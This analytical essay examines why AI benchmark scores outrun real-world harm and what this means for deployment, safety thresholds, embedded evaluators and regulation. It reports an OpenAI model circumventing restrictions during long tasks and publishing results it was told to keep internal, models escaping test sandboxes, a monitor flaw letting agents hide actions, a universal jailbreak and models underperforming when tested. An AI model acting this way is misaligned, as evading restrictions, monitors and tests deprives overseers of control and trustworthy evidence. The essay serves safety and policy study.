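The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But a specialised ability may get relatively few uses even on a popular service. If a service handles a billion conversations and one in 10,000 involves the ability, the developer has only 100,000 uses to learn from.

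Real evidence is usually weaker than the formula suggests, because uses are rarely independent. A firm that sends the same form through a model every day is mostly repeating one test. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of uses per customer and r is the correlation between the results of the same customer. With 1,000 customers, 100 uses each and a correlation of 0.1, the 100,000 uses are worth only about 9,200, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 3,100.

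Developers also miss failures. If somebody notices only a share d of them, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (d × n)

and a developer that catches one failure in ten needs ten times as many uses to reach the same confidence. Customers notice a program that crashes, but an agent that quietly ignores an instruction may leave no complaint behind.

Developers need far less use to find frequent failures than rare ones. A failure that happens once in 100 uses has a 95% chance of appearing within the first 300, so a small trial is usually enough to find it. The first weeks of limited use can therefore teach a developer a lot about common failures but little about rare disasters.

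### When use catches up

A failure that occurs on average once in 100,000 uses has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 100,000. If use then jumps to 10 million a day, the failure happens about 100 times a day, and the first one comes after about 15 minutes on average.

A single product change can cause a jump like this, as it did for ChatGPT's "thinking" models, without thousands of firms having to reorganise. Programmers who try an agent early tend to read its output, but people who later receive it inside their office software may not, so the failure rate could rise along with the number of uses. If thousands of firms rely on the same model, a flaw in it reaches all of them at once.

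A surge also produces information quickly. If the developer notices the failure on the first day and withdraws the feature, it has learned in hours, after about 100 failures, what years of light use might not have shown. If it takes a week, there will have been about 700. Neither number matters much if the failure is a garbled email, but even the first hundred could do serious damage if the failures come from an agent that can send payments or delete medical records. The developer of an open-weight model couldn't withdraw the feature.

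### Does slow adoption give developers more time?

Some people would argue that slow diffusion makes it easier to learn from deployment. If firms take years to adopt AI, fewer things can go wrong at once, and everyone else can learn from the mistakes early adopters make in public. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI can't develop some abilities without real-world use, in which case capability could never run very far ahead of use.

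The argument about time depends on what happens to the models in the meantime. The number of uses from which a developer can learn about one generation of a model is

n = u × T

where u is the number of uses a month and T is how many months the model stays in service before a stronger one replaces it. Slow adoption lowers u. It does nothing to T, which depends on how fast developers improve their models. Suppose that people use an ability 25,000 times a month and that a new model replaces the old one every four months. Each generation then gets 100,000 uses. Ruling out failure rates above one in a million takes 3 million uses, or ten years at that pace, and by then the model would be long gone.

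Three changes could save the argument. First, developers could pause or slow down, which raises T, but keeping each model for eight months instead of four only doubles the evidence and moves the bound from 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 67,000. Second, the people who do use AI could concentrate on the strongest systems, which keeps u high for those models even while most firms wait. Third, each generation could fail in much the same ways as the last, so that evidence from older models still counts. OpenAI assumes this continuity, but the assumption seems least safe when a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't.

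Slow adoption does reduce harm in the short run, because a tenth of the use produces a tenth of the failures. It also lets a cautious hospital learn from a bolder one, provided the bolder one uses the same system in a similar way and admits its mistakes.

Proposals to slow AI development affect these quantities differently. OpenAI has written that the world should be able to slow frontier development when needed, so that safety and society's resilience can keep pace. Slowing development would raise T. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from the newest models for a while, but it would widen the gap between what companies have built and what anyone outside has tried.

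### What OpenAI learned from internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes the clearest case of learning without a public release. A few months earlier, the company had let some staff use a new model that could work alone for very long periods. The model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but it also behaved in ways that the company's tests before deployment had not caught. Earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way around it. In some cases each step looked acceptable, and only the whole sequence showed that the model was working toward something its users would not have approved.

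OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. After restoring limited access, it saw no serious circumvention for several weeks.

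OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment, and the case is good as far as it goes. The old tests missed the failures because they were built for shorter tasks, and use revealed them quickly because they were frequent. But this was limited, monitored use by the company's own staff, so it supports trying a model out in stages more than releasing it to the public. The weeks without a serious incident are also weak evidence. If staff had completed 2,000 long tasks in that time (an invented figure), the developer could rule out only rates of serious incidents above about 1 in 670 tasks, even if the monitor caught everything.

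There was reason to doubt OpenAI's internal monitoring. From 21 July to 11 August, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine it. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI was still expanding the system, and the review may not have covered exactly the safeguards it had described in July. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

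Restricting a model to internal use also doesn't prevent all of its failures from affecting people outside the company. In one of OpenAI's cases, the model published a result it had been told to share only internally, and outside researchers built on it before OpenAI could take it back. The break-in at Hugging Face that July came from a test. Anthropic's models also got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A model's failures can therefore harm outsiders who have had no chance to learn how it behaves. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 at OpenAI that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested the claim. If it is roughly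 right, such failures were common enough for a company to find many of them without any public release.

### What developers could find out without the public

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made different decisions about similarly capable models. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public because of its hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 widely but had it refuse worrying requests from users the company hadn't vetted. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that before the release, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version.

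So a few experts found the most obvious weakness before any customer did. The 3/n formula describes ordinary use, in which failures turn up by chance. Experts who attack a model look for the inputs most likely to break it, so a few hours of their work can reveal more than millions of ordinary conversations. But they can find only the attacks they think of. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 suggests that users will think of others, even though the companies had been guessing about misuse for years by then.

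OpenAI has also tried to learn some of what deployment would teach it before releasing a model. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method that replays earlier conversations, with privacy protections, using a new model in place of the old one. OpenAI said this improved its estimates of how often models would misbehave after release, revealed one kind of misbehaviour before launch, and made models less likely to notice that they were in a test. For coding agents, OpenAI simulates the effects of their actions instead of letting them act on live systems.

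Replaying past conversations could easily multiply n for anything people already do. But those conversations contain only what people asked of earlier models, so the simulation is weakest where ability is furthest ahead of use. Abilities that few people used will rarely appear in the replay, and abilities that earlier models lacked may not appear at all.

However carefully the companies tested, internal trials could not show how a school would change its exams, whether a hospital's staff would keep checking an agent after six months without an error, or which criminals would find a use that the model's designers had missed. Releasing GPT-5.5 could begin to answer such questions. Restricting Mythos postponed the answers but gave defenders a head start. That seems a reasonable trade for a model that can break into company networks, because the damage from learning about misuse by experience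 could be large and hard to undo.

### Evaluators inside the companies

If the public can't use the strongest models, outsiders need another way to learn about them. Until 2026, companies mostly invited experts to test a model and check particular safety claims, as OpenAI described in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. They would be able to check whether the company follows its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training, according to his announcement in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company would "do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

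Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between what it and its evaluators know about its models. It compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but describes the parallel as imperfect. Evaluators hardly add to n, the number of uses in the formula, but they can raise d, the share of failures that somebody notices, and tell the public what they found.

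CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's arrangements, and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* goes through the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six staff | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can redact narrow categories but can't veto findings |
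| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, six staff for four months | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Talks mainly to pre-approved employees |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run, in the first phase |
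| Transluce, six weeks | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of some of the company's alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysing the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's task shows how such a review could help. Two of the claims Apollo will assess are that models have not attempted to subvert their developers during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. The second claim affects how much a clean record supports the first. A clean record over many tasks is informative if monitors would catch 90% of attempts, but provides very little evidence if they would catch 5%.

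The OpenAI agreements fall well short of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss what is going wrong. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Zvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The limit on Transluce also hinders public learning, because outsiders have no other way to learn about models that only OpenAI's staff can use.

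Investigators need time to review the material as well as access to it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. As companies run more agents for longer, the record of the agents' actions grows faster than people can read it, so d may fall even while n rises.

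Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes further than OpenAI's, but Anthropic still decides some of what the public can learn. ETV Bharat reported that Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions in METR's November report by arguing that publishing exactly what was speeding up the company's research would show other developers how to speed up theirs.

Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are also disputed. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly, although the two already run a joint business group. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter the same day asking that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR takes no money from AI companies. Amodei now wants legislation to require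 embedded evaluators, so that their presence no longer depends on a company's goodwill.

METR's staff can examine how Anthropic's employees use unreleased models, but the ban on customer data means that evidence about how outsiders use the released models stays mostly with the company.

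## How should safety plans allow for both explanations?

Developers have to choose a model's safeguards before outsiders have used it, so they rely mostly on tests. If the tests overstate ability, a developer will restrict some models that aren't dangerous. If the scores are right and adoption is slow, the danger is real even though it has caused little harm so far. A safety plan has to work in both cases, because developers often get the evidence that would show which is true after they have made the decision.

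### How a test result becomes a safeguard

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic built its first policy, in 2023, on if-then commitments of this kind. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the threshold or if the stronger safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI doesn't release a "High" model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development.

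Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. At the lower threshold, the main safeguards are classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Vetted users can get exemptions.

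Benchmark overstatement causes false alarms, in which a model's score suggests danger but the model couldn't give an attacker that much help. A miss happens when the model could help an attacker but the tests don't reveal it, because the testers used the model badly or ran the tests too late.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledges both causes of misses in its record of changes to the policy. Some of its evaluations before October 2024 left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts, though the company thought it unlikely that they had badly understated the models' abilities. One set of tests was also three days late, and Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six so that its staff wouldn't rush them. But if the longest time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 1.7-fold in three months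 and 2.8-fold in six, so the longer interval lets models improve more between tests.

Slow adoption makes a false alarm hard to recognise, though it causes neither error. We would expect a year without attacks if the model can't help attackers, but also if it can and few of them have tried using it.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Biology has unusually good evidence on false alarms, because researchers have tested people using AI as well as the AI itself. Leading models already outperformed experts on benchmarks about planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that ability helps beginners in the lab.

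Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half, chosen at random, had access only to the internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and had to find suitable methods and materials themselves. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

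Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though this was just short of statistical significance. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

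AI helped far more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two ratios measure different things, so dividing one by the other doesn't show how much the computer-based result overstates AI's help in the lab. But they suggest that much of the help with finding correct answers doesn't carry over to completing experiments successfully.

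The laboratory result is only weak evidence that AI didn't help, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 19% and 40%. If AI had really doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Suppose that someone first thought this effect exactly as likely as no effect. After a result that wasn't significant, the probability of the effect should fall to

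0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) = 40%

The 0.64 is the chance of a non-significant result if the effect is real, and the 0.95 is the chance of one if there is no effect. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, and the same calculation lowers the probability of that effect from 50% to 22%. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a modest one.

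Whether the result carries over to later models depends on why the novices failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they lacked hand skills that are hard to learn from written advice. Better models might not help much with that. But participants also struggled to assemble DNA, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, and newer models may well have fixed that. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attempt, since participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

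The trial also can't show how much AI helps experts. Anthropic wrote in a September 2026 report that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it "cannot make that same assurance" for its current models (quoted in The Western Journal, *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*, 2026).

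### The "cannot rule out" standard

Anthropic switched on its stricter biological safeguards in May 2025, a month before the trial began, without showing that any model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it rewrote its policy that February. Its models pass most quick tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high. It had also supported a long laboratory trial and found the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such a study ends.

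OpenAI used the same standard for hacking in August 2026. A model reaches its Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI said preliminary evidence meant it could not rule out this level of capability in its unreleased model Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it gave that evidence and the break-in at Hugging Face as reasons for strengthening its monitoring and containment throughout training.

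This standard makes sense when a miss would cost far more than a false alarm. A developer should apply a safeguard if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the model is really dangerous, H is the harm the safeguard would prevent in that case, and C is the cost of the safeguard. If H is 100 times C, a probability of 1% is enough. Benchmark overstatement lowers p, but it would have to push p below 1% to change the decision, and a trial that moves it from 50% to 40% comes nowhere near. For a costlier measure, such as stopping training for a year, C is much larger and the developer needs better evidence.

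The standard becomes less informative as models improve. Once every new model passes the quick tests, a developer can't rule out danger for any of them or tell from the tests which is more dangerous.

False alarms mostly harm legitimate scientists. Vaccine research often uses the same methods as work on more dangerous pathogens (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*), so a filter can't easily tell them apart. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85%, while still refusing work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The company evidently thought that most of the earlier blocks had been unnecessary. It also sells the same underlying model, with fewer blocks, as Mythos (Exame, 2026, *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude*).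 A missed threat would harm the public, who have no say in where the developer sets the filter.

A correct alarm also doesn't help if the safeguard isn't running. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that for 11 months Anthropic's classifiers didn't cover its contractors' conversations with its models.

### Too strict or too weak?

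Some critics think misuse is a smaller danger than these policies imply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls it relatively low-stakes when people can reach a model only through its developer, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse does, and the developer can then withdraw the model. That argument fails if somebody steals the model. The same post also criticises OpenAI for being too lax. It says the Critical level for hacking is extremely high, which makes a miss more likely, and that it is unclear how much assurance OpenAI would consider sufficient.

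Other critics think crossing a threshold no longer has serious enough consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The 2026 version of the policy replaces this with plans the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the old commitments.

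Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the loss of the pause commitment among his criticisms of Anthropic. Amodei replied with a list of costly steps the company had taken, including its very aggressive filtering of biology questions. The complaints about excessive filtering and weak commitments can both be right, since a company can filter too much at one threshold and promise too little at the next.

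### Measuring the speed of AI research

For AI R&D, a developer can measure the effect it is worried about instead of inferring it from a test. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI capabilities progress at twice the fastest extended rate the company has seen without much help from AI. In that case, it must be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, rather than more staff or computing power.

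Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, their combined effect is a ninefold increase. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold increase. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough to double the rate of progress.

This criterion works under both explanations of the gap. A model that scores well but doesn't help researchers won't speed up their work, so it won't cause a false alarm. Slow adoption can't hide much of a real speedup either, because AI companies use their own models quickly. If Anthropic measures progress with benchmarks, inflated scores could make progress look faster than it is only if the overstatement grows with each model. When Anthropic relied on its staff's judgement of what a model could do, as it did with Claude Opus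 4.6, it found that ruling out that the model had reached the threshold was "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it wanted.

A company can only measure an acceleration after it has begun. If the company needs three months to confirm that its pace has doubled, it will make as much progress in those months as it used to make in six. Anthropic's wording allows for this by counting a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes. Biology has no equivalent measure, because the effect to measure would be successful attacks, and developers can't wait for those before acting.

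### Planning by date or by capability

A developer can schedule safeguards by calendar date or start them when a model reaches a certain ability. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a dated goal. In February 2026, the company set a target of becoming, by 1 January 2027, at least as good at finding ways past its biological filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It declared the goal met on 6 October. A dated goal gets slow work started, but the date may be too late if capabilities arrive early.

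A plan that waits for a capability wastes less work if progress is slow. The safeguard then has to be ready by the time the danger arrives, so work on it must begin at an earlier level of ability:

starting level = M / 2^(L/D)

If a safeguard takes 12 months to build and models' time horizons double every four months, work on it has to begin when models reach an eighth of the time horizon considered dangerous.

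Benchmark overstatement provides some of this warning by accident. If scores are seven times too high and double every four months, they reach the dangerous level 11 months before the real ability does, so a developer who starts work when the uncorrected score reaches that level has 11 months to finish. If the scores are right, the same rule gives no warning. Anyone who lowers the scores to correct for overstatement should therefore also lower the score at which work starts, or they will lose the warning.

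Anthropic's early policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer" for this purpose, but the company found that its techniques couldn't confidently predict how far a model was from danger, so it relied on observation and rough predictions instead. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI announced safeguards because it expected upcoming models to reach its High level.

### A planner who doesn't know which date is right

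Suppose a forecast based on benchmark scores puts a dangerous milestone 12 months away. If the scores are seven times too high, the milestone arrives about 11 months later, in month 23, which we round to 24. The planner thinks the two dates are equally likely. The lead times in the table are invented.

| Work, if it starts today | Time needed | Milestone in month 12 | Milestone in month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
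| Monitoring the company's own agents | 3 months | Ready | Ready |
| A few isolated computing clusters as a stopgap | 4 months | Ready, and needed | Ready, but full security makes it unnecessary |
| Full security for model weights | 18 months | 6 months late | Ready |
| A new method for aligning models | 22 months | 10 months late | Ready |

Monitoring is useful whether the milestone comes early or late. So is defence against disease, which would be worth having even if the milestone never arrived. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a programme from May 2026 that helps trusted developers prepare for pandemics. The stopgap is fully useful only if the milestone comes early, and the new alignment method only if it comes late. Strict filters annoy users for as long as they run but are quick to switch on, so the planner can build them now and wait for better evidence before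 using them.

Securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, is the hardest case. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. The table below shows how many months the weights remain insecure after the milestone arrives.

| When the 18 months of work begin | Early milestone | Late milestone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| In 6 months | 12 | 0 | 6 |
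| In 12 months | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| When the milestone arrives | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Waiting for proof is the worst choice whichever date is right. Starting today rather than in six months helps only if the milestone comes early, so its value depends on how likely that is. Starting today avoids an average of three months of exposure if the chance is 50%, and about two and a half weeks if it is 10%. Even the smaller reduction may be worthwhile if the main cost is spending the same money sooner, but security also slows researchers down, and starting earlier slows them down for longer.

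Real lead times could be longer than 18 months. At the AI R&D threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security of roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. RAND described level 5, which should withstand the most capable states, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. A company can't get that help on demand once a test result comes in. The think tank IFP recommends that American agencies agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility.

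A developer can also delay the milestone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This plan combines a date with a condition. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. In the example, a six-week delay would cut the exposure from six months to four and a half if the milestone is early, and removing it would take four such delays.

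Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that aligning superintelligent AI needs far more lead time than this, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If he is right, a planner who starts today misses both dates. Any single company that delayed for that long would lose its lead, and Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months at most in a typical case, so Lifland thinks such a long slowdown probably needs an international agreement.

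## When should governments act if the cause of the gap is uncertain?

Governments usually need years to pass a major law, while the best AI models improve noticeably from month to month, so lawmakers have to start before they know how dangerous the models will be when the law takes effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier description of the dilemma, which adds that a sudden leap in AI ability could make the harm impossible to reduce by the time the evidence arrives.

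The gap between tests and real use is one source of the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. But tests can also understate danger. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and in experiments some have performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere. Governments therefore can't discount every alarming score.

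### How each explanation changes the costs

If benchmark scores overstate ability, a law written today may take effect before the danger exists and impose duties designed for abilities the models don't have. Waiting does little harm in this case because the danger comes later than forecast. If the scores are right and adoption is slow, waiting is dangerous for misuse and loss of control, because the ability already exists and the lack of visible harm is misleading. For jobs, slow adoption delays the harm, so waiting is less harmful unless firms catch up abruptly.

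A rule that slows AI adoption costs more when the tools work. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, and if overstated scores explain most of the gap, faster adoption would bring in much less.

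Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). This shows that lawmakers can undo an early rule, which limits the harm from mistakes. The replacement doesn't show that the original law was a mistake, because the state was also under legal pressure. The privacy group EPIC said that the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

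### A decision with invented costs

As in the safety planner's example, a dangerous ability arrives in month 12 if the scores are right and adoption is slow, and in month 24 if the scores are about seven times too high. A law takes 12 months to write and bring into force. The government can start now, or wait a year and learn which explanation is right.

Each month of danger without the law costs 5 units. Starting the law now costs 40 units if the scores turn out to be overstated, because firms have to meet poorly targeted requirements a year too soon. The table leaves out the ordinary cost of the law, which the country pays either way.

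| | Scores overstated | Scores right, adoption slow |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 40 | 0 |
| Wait a year | 0 | 60 |

If q is the probability that the scores are right, starting now is cheaper when

q × 60 > (1 − q) × 40

which means when q is above 40%. So a government that thinks overstatement is the more likely explanation may still do better by starting now. If the monthly harm is 10 units rather than 5, the choice flips at 25%.

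The next table shows the results when only the time it takes to make the law changes. Each cost is how much more that choice costs than the other.

| Months to make the law | Cost of starting now if scores are overstated | Cost of waiting if scores are right | Start now if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 15 | 73% |
| 6 | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| 12 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 18 | 10 | 60 | 14% |
| 20 or more | 0 or less | 60 | 0% |

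With an 18-month lead time, a government that waits leaves people exposed for six months even if the scores are overstated. That exposure cancels 30 of the 40 units that waiting saves. With a lead time of 20 months or more, waiting never has a net benefit.

Real lead times cover most of this range. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a law on the most powerful AI models, in June 2025. The governor signed it that December and signed the final amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Time horizons would grow more than 20-fold in the roughly 18 months from passage to effect if they doubled every four months. Illinois allowed only six months between the governor's signature and the start of most duties under a similar law. The shortest lead time is three months, for the first deadlines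 in the accord that six technology companies signed with the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and nobody can force the companies to meet its deadlines.

The example assumes that a year of waiting settles the question, but it may not. We would expect a year without attacks under either explanation, so the government could lose a year and learn nothing. It could instead start with rules that produce evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* looks at public transparency, access for outside researchers and reports of adverse events. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

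Disclosure also costs less if the alarm is false. If it costs 10 units instead of 40 and prevents only half as much harm, the choice at a 12-month lead time changes at 25%.

### Laws that wait for a trigger

A legislature can pass a law now and let its costliest duties begin only when an indicator crosses a stated level. Most of the time needed to legislate and prepare then passes before the danger arrives, and the government doesn't impose the duties while the evidence is weak. AI companies' if-then commitments work this way, and 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Bengio and colleagues caution that there is little evidence of how well such practices reduce risk.

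The main difficulty is choosing what should trigger a law. If the trigger is a benchmark that overstates ability, the law will take effect too early, but waiting for actual harm would be too late. In New York, companies will mostly do the measuring, because the law requires each large developer to define and assess its own thresholds, according to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements*.

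Some proposals would give officials the power to decide when to act instead of setting a fixed trigger in advance. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Governments would not have to choose an indicator years ahead, but officials would have to judge the evidence under pressure while companies disputed it.

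### Time to adapt, and what to do with it

Another approach is to delay the spread of a dangerous ability so that others can prepare. Anthropic did this when it kept its Mythos model from the general public. Governments can do something similar through export controls, since a rival with fewer chips needs longer to catch up. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A revised bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. But controls don't always hold. Lau and colleagues report that by May the department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

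Extra time is most useful if the scores are accurate and institutions are slow. If the scores overstate what models can do, defenders already have extra months. Either way, the delay is limited. Even if governments stretched the lag of open-weight models to a year, a hospital group that needs two years to repair its systems would still be exposed for about a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put resilience first. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue for strengthening institutions so that they can absorb harm from any source. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because this concentrates power and creates single points of failure. Bengio and colleagues also warn against relying on a small number of models. According to Tawil, people who expect slow change think attempts to limit AI development are premature and probably counterproductive.

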